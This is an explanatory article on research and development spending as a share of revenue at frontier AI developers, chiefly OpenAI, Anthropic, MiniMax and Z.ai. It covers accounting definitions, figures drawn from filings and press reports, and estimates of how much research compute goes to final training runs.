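# Research and development spending as a share of revenue at frontier AI companies

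## What the ratio of research spending to revenue measures

Research intensity is a company's research and development spending divided by its revenue in the same period. A company that has $100 million in revenue in a year and spends $90 million on research has a research intensity of 90%. Some AI developers have exceeded 100% in some years. Frontier AI companies train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, and their research spending covers the staff, computing and data that go into new models and methods. The largest of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

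The ratio links commercial success to the pace of AI development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) says that these companies keep improving their technology by adding computing and labour. Customers pay for some of that and investors pay for the rest. If the ratio stays constant, a company that doubles its revenue also doubles its research budget. When research costs more than the revenue left after serving customers and running sales and administration, the company has to cover the difference with new or earlier money from investors. Two companies can therefore have equal research budgets even though one earns four times as much as the other, and the one that earns less may have to raise money before it can build its next model.

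Only some companies publish accounts detailed enough to calculate the ratio. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to corporations whose research spending also covers other products, and SpaceXAI shares a parent with a rocket business. Most of the usable evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

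### From revenue to operating loss

An income statement begins with revenue, the money a company has earned from customers in a period. The company first subtracts cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving those customers. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after that cost. The company then subtracts spending on research, sales and administration. If the result is negative, it has made an operating loss.

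Net loss also includes charges below the operating line, which can be very large at AI companies. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, but its operating loss was $1.3 billion. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) attribute $94.3 billion of the net loss to loans and similar contracts that will turn into shares. The shares Anthropic owed became more valuable as its valuation rose, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. These charges are not research spending, so net loss is a poor guide to what a company spends on developing models.

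Computing costs appear in more than one place in the income statement. Research compute includes training a model, which means running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. It also includes the many smaller experiments engineers run before a big training run to find out which methods work, and the running of existing models, which engineers often use to generate training data. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers, and when the answers go to customers, the expense belongs in cost of revenue. The same chips can do both jobs on the same day, so the company has to keep records of who used them and for what.

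Under US accounting rules, a company generally records research as an expense in the period when the work takes place. The Financial Accounting Standards Board set this rule in 1974 because it considered the future benefits of any single research project too uncertain. By contrast, a company records a factory as an asset and charges its cost gradually over the factory's working life, a process called depreciation. Servers bought for research also count as assets if they have other uses, and companies can treat some software development as an asset too. International accounting standards require companies to treat late-stage development as an asset once a project passes tests of technical and commercial feasibility, so a company that reports under them can have a lower research expense for the same work.

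Immediate expensing matters a good deal when revenue is growing quickly. Suppose the company with $100 million of revenue spends its $90 million on a model that brings in $300 million over the following two years. Its research intensity is 90% in the year of training, and it records none of the training cost in the two years when the model earns that revenue. If the company had spread the cost over three years, the yearly charge would have been $30 million. Research intensity therefore compares this year's research spending with revenue from earlier research. A high ratio alone doesn't show whether the current research will be very profitable or never earn anything.

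### One company and four ratios

Journalists and analysts often quote other ratios that resemble research intensity. More detailed accounts for the same invented company help show how they differ. Its revenue is $100 million. Cost of revenue is $40 million, of which $35 million is inference for customers. Research spending is $90 million, made up of $60 million for computing, $25 million for staff and $5 million for data. Sales and administration cost $25 million, which leaves an operating loss of $55 million. The company also buys $80 million of servers during the year, which will last four years. The computing figures already include one year's depreciation on these servers, $20 million. The company rents the rest of its computing.

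| Measure | Calculation ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research intensity | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Research compute over revenue | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Total compute over revenue | (60 + 35) ÷ 100 | 95% |
| Capital expenditure over revenue | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |

The ratio of research compute spending to revenue excludes spending on researchers and data, so it is always lower than research intensity. The gap widens when companies bid up researchers' pay. The ratio is still useful because outsiders can sometimes estimate compute spending when they know nothing about salaries.

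The ratio of total compute spending to revenue combines research with the cost of serving customers, and the two change differently as a company grows. If the invented company doubles its sales to $200 million and keeps its research compute spending the same, inference for customers rises to about $70 million. Research compute falls from 60% of revenue to 30%, while total compute falls only from 95% to 65%. The total compute ratio can also rise without any change in research, for instance when customers give the model longer tasks at the same price.

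Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. It appears on the income statement later, as depreciation, and only part of it goes toward research. A company that rents all its computing has almost no capital expenditure, however much research it does. Data-center owners' spending isn't a measure of frontier research either. According to an estimate for Epoch AI, OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

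Purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity, are even less closely related to research spending. They become expenses only as the capacity arrives. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, more than fifty times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That ratio reflects something about the company's exposure to a fall in demand, but almost nothing about its research.

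### Hard cases

The definition of research spending turns on the purpose of the work. That settles most items easily, but a few need more thought.

Research spending includes the full cost of failed training runs. If the invented company spends $20 million on a run that produces no usable model, that $20 million is research spending, just as it would be for a successful run. The company has already expensed the computing, so it has no asset to write off, and the failure may not be visible in its accounts. Counting only the runs that led to released models would greatly understate the cost of progress. Epoch AI compared total research compute with the compute used for final training runs at three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs made up a minority of the spending at each. Experiments account for much of the rest, and most of them never lead directly to a product.

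Inference for a company's own researchers is technically the same operation as inference for a customer, but its purpose determines where the cost belongs. When a researcher has a model write the code for an experiment, grade another model's answers or produce training data, the computing belongs in research spending at what it cost the company, which may be far below the list price. If the same model drafts a sales contract, the cost falls under sales and administration. A company that books all of its inference to cost of revenue will understate both its research intensity and its gross margin, and the error grows as the company uses its own models for more of its research.

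Answering free users' questions is a cost of doing business, not research, even when the company later trains on the conversations. Some companies put that cost in cost of revenue, while others treat it as a kind of marketing. It can be large. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh that quotes extensively from the news outlet The Information, says about 95% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users don't pay. Anthropic has fewer nonpaying users, and The Information calculated that including the cost of serving them would have lowered the company's projected 2025 gross margin from 40% to about 38%. Where a company records this cost doesn't affect its research intensity as long as it measures research spending directly. But an outsider who estimates research spending by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers from the total computing bill will wrongly count the cost of serving free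 users as research.

Tuning a model for one product only sometimes counts as research and development. Training a general model further to power a new coding tool counts in the ordinary accounting sense, because the company is developing a product. US rules exclude adapting an existing capability to a particular customer's needs and routine work to refine a product already on sale. So if a bank pays to have a model adapted to its own documents, the work is part of the cost of serving the bank. Honest accountants might well disagree about whether monthly updates to a model that customers already use count as research and development.

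Researchers at these companies receive much of their pay in shares. Accounting rules treat that pay as an expense, spread over the years in which the employee earns the shares. Research intensity should include it because existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. Many companies also publish "adjusted" results that leave it out. At Anthropic, leaving it out is enough to turn an operating loss into a profit. The company's stock pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. For the same half-year, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes stock pay and noncash charitable contributions. A research ratio based on adjusted expenses is lower, and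 it suits the question of how fast a company is using up its cash.

An investor that owns data centers can pay for its stake partly in computing credits, which give the company the right to use them. When researchers use the credits, the company records an expense because it has consumed something of value, even though it pays no cash. That expense belongs in the ratio of research spending to revenue, but a measure of cash spending would miss it. The investor may also price the credits above what a large customer would pay in cash, which would inflate the ratio.

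Even without credits, the supplier and the investor are often the same company. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, on the blog capefearadvisors, estimates that Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs in 2025. Some of the money invested in frontier research thus returns to one of the investors as payment for computing.

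### Which revenue goes underneath

The ratio also depends on which revenue figure is used as the denominator. Recognised revenue is what a company has booked in its accounts for a past period. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter, scaled up to a full year. Companies and reporters often prefer run-rate revenue because it is larger and more current for a fast-growing business.

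According to The Information, as quoted by Parekh, OpenAI calculates its annualized revenue by multiplying its revenue for the latest four weeks by 13. Anthropic does the same with sales to developers who connect their software to its models, then adds 12 times the monthly revenue from subscriptions active on the day of the calculation. Both figures are projections rather than records of money earned, and they assume that the latest month will repeat for a year. Growth makes them too low as forecasts, and cancellations could make them too high.

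Dividing a full year of research spending by a run-rate revenue figure from the end of that year makes the ratio too low when revenue is growing. Anthropic recognised $4.585 billion of revenue in 2025, and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a commercial research firm, puts its run-rate revenue at the end of the year at $9 billion. Using the run-rate figure would roughly halve the ratio. A run-rate figure is legitimate if research spending is annualised in the same way, so that December's spending times twelve is divided by December's revenue times twelve. That ratio describes only one month, and a single large training run can distort it.

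Companies also differ in how they report cloud sales. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell developers' AI models to their own cloud customers and keep part of the price. A developer can book the whole sale as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense (gross reporting), or book only what it receives (net reporting). The choice depends on which company, called the principal, controls the service that reaches the customer.

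OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal for sales of OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud. According to The Information's reporting in early 2026, OpenAI received 20% of those sales and counted only that 20% as revenue. Anthropic considers itself the principal, so it records the full amount that cloud customers pay as revenue and the partners' share as a sales and marketing expense. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also describes this treatment. When customers spend $100 through a cloud partner, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue, while OpenAI reported $20 under that arrangement. Both treatments follow US accounting rules. OpenAI also shares 20% of its own revenue with Microsoft under a separate agreement, and it reports that revenue before subtracting Microsoft's share.

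The same research spending produces a higher research intensity when measured against net revenue instead of gross revenue. If a company's customers pay $100 million, cloud partners keep $15 million of it, and research costs $60 million, research intensity is 60% on gross revenue and about 71% on net revenue.

Anthropic's published accounts put an upper limit on this distortion. More than 40% of its revenue comes through the three cloud marketplaces, and Strauss and O'Reilly criticise the company for not disclosing how much it pays each partner. But those payments are included in sales, marketing and partnership spending, which Franzen reports as $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Even if all of that spending had gone to cloud partners, net revenue would have been about $13.1 billion, and research spending as a share of net revenue would have been about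 1.24 times its share of gross revenue. The correction is worth making in a comparison with OpenAI, but it is too small to turn a low ratio into a high one.

### What Anthropic's compute line can bound

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit to US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Franzen lists the filing's main expense lines as compute and infrastructure; personnel; and sales, marketing and partnerships. These lines group most costs by what Anthropic bought, but calculating research intensity requires grouping them by purpose. Computing for research and computing for customers appear together. Sacra cautions that the compute line includes spending beyond serving customers and does not establish a gross margin.

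One press account, however, gives separate figures for the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. These cannot both be parts of the compute line, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts at $8.945 billion. They are also inconsistent with the operating loss, because with personnel and sales they would total about $18.4 billion, while Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion. The numbers might fit if the $9.7 billion included researchers' pay, but Kahn describes it as computing and infrastructure. It is safer to work from the single compute line and consider what can be inferred from it.

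Anthropic's total compute spending equalled 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so its research compute was at most 48% of revenue. Total research spending could have been a higher share, because researchers' pay is recorded on another line. In the first half of 2026, all of Anthropic's spending outside sales, marketing and partnerships came to about 85% of revenue. Research spending, including pay, must have been a smaller share than that, because the 85% also includes the cost of serving customers.

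The compute line alone sets no comparable lower limit on research spending, because nearly all of the computing could have gone to customers. To set one, an outsider needs a separate figure for the cost of serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI took a gross margin of 40% from an article in The Information, treated the other 60% of revenue as inference, and used the training costs in the same article as research compute. It calls the results somewhat speculative. The method probably overestimates inference slightly, because Anthropic's cost of revenue also includes other costs of selling its products. Better disclosure would remove much of the guesswork. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require companies to disclose how many tokens (the small pieces of text or other data by which they bill most usage) they process for customers, and the cost of each. Multiplying the two would give the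 cost of serving customers, and most of the remaining compute would be research.

The compute line is more informative about large changes over time. It was 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, by Rijo's account, and 48% in the second quarter of 2026. If research compute had not fallen as a share of revenue between those dates, serving customers in early 2025 would have cost more than twice what they paid. That is very hard to believe, given a projected gross margin of 40% for 2025 as a whole. So the share of Anthropic's revenue spent on research compute almost certainly fell, and probably by a lot, though nobody outside the company can give an exact figure for either date.

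Smaller changes are much harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, compute expense rose again, to 58% of revenue on Sacra's figures. Anthropic had bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, equal to about half of the quarter's compute expense. In the amended filing that Rijo quotes, it described such capacity as significantly more expensive than what it buys under multi-year contracts. Some of the increase therefore reflects higher prices, and the rest could come from research, serving customers or both. Anthropic's shift from renting cloud services to leasing equipment also complicates comparisons. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the company records cloud services as an expense when the capacity becomes available, but treats leased equipment more like an investment and spreads its cost over time. If a lease counts as a form of borrowing, part of each payment is interest,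 which is excluded from operating expenses, so reported compute expense can fall even when the company uses as much computing as before.

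## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have spent

OpenAI provides the clearest figures on research spending because its accounts list research and development separately. It spent $7.81 billion on research in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, a research intensity of 211%. In 2025 it spent $19.18 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or 147%. Anthropic's income statement doesn't list research separately, but its accounts cover nine more months, to the end of September 2026. Its total computing costs fell much more steeply as a share of revenue. The two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent several times their revenue on research in 2025.

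### OpenAI's audited accounts

OpenAI is privately held and doesn't have to publish accounts. Its figures became public in June 2026, when *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) listed the main lines from audited financial documents Zitron had seen. The Financial Times verified them independently.

| Line | 2024 ($ billion) | Share of revenue | 2025 ($ billion) | Share of revenue |
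|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 100% | 13.07 | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 72% | 7.50 | 57% |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 211% | 19.18 | 147% |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 30% | 5.73 | 44% |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 25% | 1.57 | 12% |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 237% | 20.92 | 160% |

Research spending grew about two and a half times in a year, but it fell as a share of revenue because revenue grew three and a half times. Each additional dollar of revenue in 2025 came with about $1.21 of additional research spending, which is high by ordinary standards but much less than the $2.11 per dollar of the year before.

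OpenAI's revenue did not cover any of its research spending in 2024 or 2025. In 2025 the company had $5.57 billion left after the cost of revenue, and it spent $7.30 billion on sales, marketing and administration. Even with no researchers or training runs, it would have made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion that year and about $1 billion in 2024. Gross margin rose from 28% to 43%, but sales and marketing spending grew more than fivefold and offset the gain.

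OpenAI's 2025 net loss of $38.5 billion got more attention than its research spending. Most of the difference between the net loss and the operating loss comes from a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and similar instruments, in the year OpenAI converted to a for-profit company. Other investors' shares of the loss then reduced the total. Neither item affects research and development spending as a share of revenue.

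The documents also list OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main computing supplier. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of these payments as research and development, which was 55% of its total R&D spending. Zitron believes this was most likely the cost of training models. If all of it was for computing, OpenAI spent 81% of its 2025 revenue on research compute, or more if other suppliers also provided some. The remaining $8.59 billion of R&D spending covers everything else, including researchers' pay and data. OpenAI recorded another $6.05 billion in payments to Microsoft as cost of revenue, so it paid Microsoft about $1.75 for research for every dollar it paid for serving customers.

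OpenAI recorded $527 million of its Microsoft payments under sales and marketing. If it counts the cost of serving free users as marketing, the computing it bought from Microsoft to serve them was small compared with its research spending. Zitron's article doesn't reproduce the notes to the accounts, so it doesn't show how OpenAI allocates the cost of serving free users or how much of its research spending is stock compensation.

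Before the accounts leaked, Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, which would be 64% of the audited research total and 135% of revenue. That would leave $2.8 billion for staff, data and other research costs, a plausible amount for a company of OpenAI's size at the time. The estimate is therefore compatible with the audited total, though this is only a partial check.

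OpenAI's results for 2026 should become public when it sells shares. Parekh reports that the company has filed paperwork for an offering, which observers now expect in 2027. OpenAI's revenue was changing very quickly in 2025, so the 147% for that year is not a reliable guide to the current ratio.

### Anthropic's compute bill

The closest line to research and development spending in Anthropic's income statement is compute and infrastructure, which covers both research and serving customers but excludes researchers' pay. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on this line in the first nine months of 2025, or 172% of its $2.55 billion in revenue. In the same months of 2026, it spent $18.81 billion, or 57% of its $33.24 billion in revenue.

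Anthropic reported its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on November 2, a week after the original. An outside accounting firm has audited the annual figures, but Strauss and O'Reilly note that the 2026 results are unaudited.

Press accounts of the two filings contain enough ratios and growth rates to work out the compute line for seven quarters in a row.

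| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 251% |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 176% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 148% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | about 147% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 72% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 48% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 58% |

Anthropic spent roughly $7.4 billion on computing in 2025, about 160% of its revenue. The figures for the first three quarters come from two sources. Parekh gives the cost per dollar of revenue for the first quarter and the yearly growth rate for the second, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the growth rate for the third. The three figures add up to the nine-month total in the filing, so the method seems sound. The fourth-quarter figure is less exact because Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026)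 gives revenue per dollar of compute as both 67 cents and 69 cents, which puts the quarter's compute bill at either $3.04 billion or $2.96 billion.

The ratio dropped quickly in early 2025, when revenue was so small that a few hundred million dollars of new sales made a large difference. Anthropic's revenue had been only $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. The ratio then stayed close to 150% for the second half of 2025. Most of the later fall took place in two quarters, between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, when revenue grew more than fivefold and compute spending nearly doubled.

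One reason for the jump is that Anthropic buys computing in advance. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that it typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs over the next few quarters are largely fixed. They compare it to an airline that has to pay for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. The ratio in any one quarter therefore depends heavily on how revenue compares with what the company expected a year or more earlier. If demand is much higher than expected, revenue rises at once, but the compute bill doesn't rise until the company buys more capacity at short notice.

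In the third quarter of 2026, more expensive short-term capacity made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill, and revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72, from $2.08 in the second quarter. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, the news site TechCrunch considers the weaker margin more likely temporary than lasting. The second quarter could just as well be the exception, since Anthropic was then serving far more demand than it had bought capacity for in advance. Across the two quarters, compute spending was 54% of revenue, which is probably a better guide to mid-2026 than either quarter alone.

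As a share of revenue, staff costs fell faster than compute costs. Anthropic spent $489 million on personnel in the third quarter of 2025, or 35% of revenue, and $1.71 billion a year later, or 10%. The 2026 figure was slightly below the previous quarter's $1.86 billion, which Dina attributes to some employees' stock options having fully vested and no longer generating an expense. Stock pay still made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's total. The falling staff share therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic paid its researchers less or employed fewer of them.

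Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's total operating expenses at $17.5 billion for the third quarter, up from $10.6 billion in the second. Compute accounts for $4.3 billion of the increase. Another $2 billion is a noncash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, which is unrelated to research. Compute spending as a share of revenue excludes that charge, so it is a better guide to research spending than the operating margin, which fell from 8% to −3%.

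### How much of Anthropic's bill is research

To estimate research spending from the compute bill, an outsider has to subtract the cost of serving customers and add researchers' pay. The best evidence on that cost covers the first half of 2026, when the compute bill was $8.945 billion and revenue was $16.29 billion.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill went to serving customers. Kahn's article on the same filing puts that share at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the bill. This cost would leave a gross margin of 85%, the same figure that appears in the title of Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The three accounts probably draw on a single disclosure, so their agreement makes a misprint unlikely but isn't independent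 confirmation.

If the $2.4 billion figure is right, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion, or 40% of revenue, on computing that did not serve customers. Most of that spending was presumably for research.

The same calculation may explain Kahn's other figure, $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which is larger than Anthropic's entire compute line. Personnel costs, sales costs of $3.17 billion and Kahn's two figures together came to about $18.4 billion, which implies personnel costs of about $3.1 billion in the half-year. Adding that to the $6.5 billion gives about $9.6 billion, close to Kahn's figure. The $9.7 billion therefore probably includes pay, which would make the article's description of it too narrow.

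Some of Anthropic's employees work in sales or administration. If half of the personnel costs were for research, total research spending was about $8.1 billion, or 50% of revenue, and if all of them were, it was about 60%. A defensible estimate for the first half of 2026 is therefore 50% to 60% of revenue. On these numbers, the share can't have been higher than about 70%, because that is what remains after subtracting the cost of serving customers and all spending on sales, marketing and partnerships.

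The $2.4 billion figure for serving customers is the weak point. It is about 15% of revenue, while the 40% gross margin projected for 2025 implied about 60%. That is a very steep fall within about a year, and some of it may come from a change in what the company counts. For instance, a narrow definition of serving customers might leave out free users or capacity that stands idle between peaks in demand. But the margin can't still have been 40%, because serving customers would then have cost $9.8 billion in the half-year, more than Anthropic spent on all of its computing.

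The figures for 2025 are rougher. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on research compute at $4.1 billion, or 89% of the revenue the company later reported in its filing. Adding Epoch AI's figure of $2.7 billion for serving customers brings total compute spending to $6.8 billion, but the ratios in the filing imply about $7.4 billion. If the $0.6 billion difference was all research, research compute was just over 100% of revenue.

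Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, which together came to $2.9 billion. Counting all of that as research would raise Anthropic's 2025 ratio from 89% to about 150%, though some of it was certainly sales and administration. OpenAI's 147% for the same year falls within that range, so there's no good evidence that Anthropic was much less research-intensive than OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic's 50% to 60% is for 2026, so comparing it with OpenAI's 147% mostly shows the difference between the two years.

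### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax makes chatbots and video generators, and Z.ai develops the GLM family of language models. The prospectuses for their Hong Kong share sales list research compute separately from the computing used to serve customers. According to figures Epoch AI compiled, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, or 268% of its $53 million revenue. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, or 678% of its $27 million revenue.

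These ratios exclude researchers' pay, so total research spending was a larger share of revenue. MiniMax spent another $48 million on staff, and Z.ai another $72 million. If all of those employees had worked on research, the ratios would be about 360% for MiniMax and 940% for Z.ai.

Such high ratios reflect low revenue more than lavish research. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research compute as Z.ai did over a comparable twelve months, and about 35 times as much as MiniMax. But a developer has to pay for some experiments and training before it has a model anyone will buy, and in 2025 Z.ai and MiniMax had only begun to sell theirs. Anthropic looked similar in early 2025, when its total compute bill was two and a half times its revenue.

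The companies also divide their costs differently. Research compute made up 45% of total expenses at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai, against 42% at Anthropic in 2025 on Epoch AI's estimate. Computing for customers made up 12% at MiniMax, 3% at Z.ai and 28% at Anthropic. For every dollar spent on serving customers, Z.ai spent about $20 on research compute, MiniMax $3.70 and Anthropic $1.50. The ratio is lower at the companies with more revenue, as one would expect if serving costs grow with sales while research has a large fixed component. Three companies are too few to establish the pattern, though, and Anthropic's later spending complicates it. In the first half of 2026, with far higher sales, Anthropic apparently spent about $2.70 on other computing for every dollar spent on serving customers.

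The Chinese figures also have problems. Epoch AI's separate study of training runs puts MiniMax's spending on research compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, almost the same as the $142 million for the last nine of those months. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on research compute in the final quarter of 2024, which is unlikely, so they probably come from different readings of the prospectus. Z.ai's figure is somewhat too low because it covers only fees to outside computing suppliers and omits the cost of hardware the company owns.

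### Laboratories inside larger companies

Group-wide accounts are a poor guide to what Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI spend. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta both reported their research and development spending in their annual reports for 2024. Alphabet spent $49.3 billion, or 14% of its $350.0 billion revenue, and Meta spent $43.9 billion, or 27% of its $164.5 billion revenue. OpenAI's research and development spending that year was 211% of its revenue.

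Alphabet's reported research spending also covers search, advertising systems, cloud software, phones and self-driving cars. Meta's includes work on its social networks and virtual-reality headsets. Almost all of the two companies' revenue comes from advertising and other products that existed long before today's language models. If a laboratory inside a company of Alphabet's size spent $15 billion a year on research and earned $3 billion in revenue from selling its models, its research spending would be 500% of its own revenue but would add only about four percentage points to the group's ratio. Even if the laboratory doubled its spending, the change in the group's ratio would be hard to distinguish from the effect of higher research spending on phones.

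Even full accounts for the laboratory wouldn't establish its research spending as a share of revenue, because its revenue is hard to define. When a new model improves search results, the benefit appears as advertising revenue. An accountant could credit some of that to the laboratory, but the amount would be a matter of judgement. The group-wide ratio still shows that the company can pay for a frontier laboratory out of its existing business, since it spends only 14% of its revenue on all research combined. OpenAI couldn't do this in 2024 or 2025.

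SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026, combines its AI business with rockets and satellite internet, so the research line for the whole group would mix frontier models with engines and spacecraft. Owning data centers also complicates the figures, because the cost of a company's own servers reaches its expenses only gradually. During a rapid build-out, its research expense can lag well behind the cash it spends on research. Tully describes capital expenditure as mushrooming at SpaceX, whereas Anthropic's was just $482 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's expenses have so far stayed much closer to its actual use of computing, although its new equipment leases will weaken that connection.

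### What the money buys

Training runs for released models account for a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, estimated that these runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to smaller experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

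The study puts OpenAI's final runs at about $500 million of an estimated $5 billion. That $500 million is 13% of the 2024 revenue in OpenAI's audited accounts. Research spending was 211% of revenue, and would still have been close to 200% without the final runs. Forecasts of research spending based on the cost of one large training run can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten if they leave out the experiments around it.

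The method for the two Chinese companies starts from the research compute in their prospectuses. Denain and Wu then estimated what the final runs cost, using the number of arithmetic operations each model needed:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can theoretically perform in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. The study assumes Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at the usual numerical precision. At 25% utilisation, each chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour (989 trillion × 0.25 × 3,600 seconds). A run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore take about 1.1 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $2.2 million.

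Neither utilisation nor price is known exactly, so the study uses ranges of 15% to 35% for utilisation in ordinary training and $1.50 to $3.00 for an hour of chip time. The same run costs $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces answers and learns from how well they score, uses chips less efficiently because much of the work is generating the answers. The study's main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%, which would make reinforcement learning considerably more expensive.

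To combine the uncertainties, Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random. Within a simulation, they cautiously gave every model the same computing price and the same utilisation. If each model had its own random price, high and low draws would partly cancel out and make the final range too narrow, because a company that overpays for computing probably overpays on all its models.

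Companies pay for the research behind a model some months before they release it, so the study also had to assume a delay. It matched each year of spending with the models released in the year beginning one quarter later. Assuming a longer delay could move a large model into or out of the count.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, its video generator, which accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of the company's final training runs. The estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), close to the other two companies' shares. This figure is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's training runs from the numerator but leaves its experiments in the denominator.

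These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation may differ. Chips often sit idle during experiments while engineers fix a failed job or wait for the next one, but companies try to keep the chips busy throughout a final run. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of useful computation than of spending. The study also leaves out models that companies sold privately without a public release, although its authors don't expect that to matter much.

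Even allowing for large errors, exploration was the larger expense at all three companies. In principle, they could increase or cut most of their research compute without changing the size of the models they release. A company can always find more experiments to run if it has the money, and one short of cash could run fewer and still train its next model, at some risk of training it badly.

Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier spend relatively less on exploration, since they can learn from the leaders which methods work. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. They drew no conclusion, because the study covers only three companies and the interval around MiniMax's share is wide.

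### The figures side by side

The last column of the table shows how each spending figure was obtained or checked. "Audited" means an outside accounting firm checked it, "filed" means the company gave it to a regulator or stock exchange, "reported" means it comes from the press, and "estimated" means someone calculated it from other numbers. Rows for total compute include the cost of serving customers, and rows for research compute exclude researchers' pay.

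| Company and period | What the figure covers | Spending | Revenue | Share of revenue | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research spending | $7.81 billion | $3.70 billion | 211% | Zitron | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research compute | about $5 billion | $3.70 billion | about 135% | Denain and Wu | Estimated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Research spending | $19.18 billion | $13.07 billion | 147% | Zitron | Audited, leaked |
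| OpenAI, 2025 | Research payments to Microsoft | $10.59 billion | $13.07 billion | 81% | Zitron | Audited, leaked |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Research compute | $4.1 billion | $4.59 billion | 89% | Epoch AI | Reported |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Total compute | about $7.4 billion | $4.59 billion | about 160% | Calculated from filed ratios | Estimated |
| Anthropic, January–September 2025 | Total compute | $4.38 billion | $2.55 billion | 172% | Sacra | Filed |
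| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | Total compute | $18.81 billion | $33.24 billion | 57% | Sacra | Filed |
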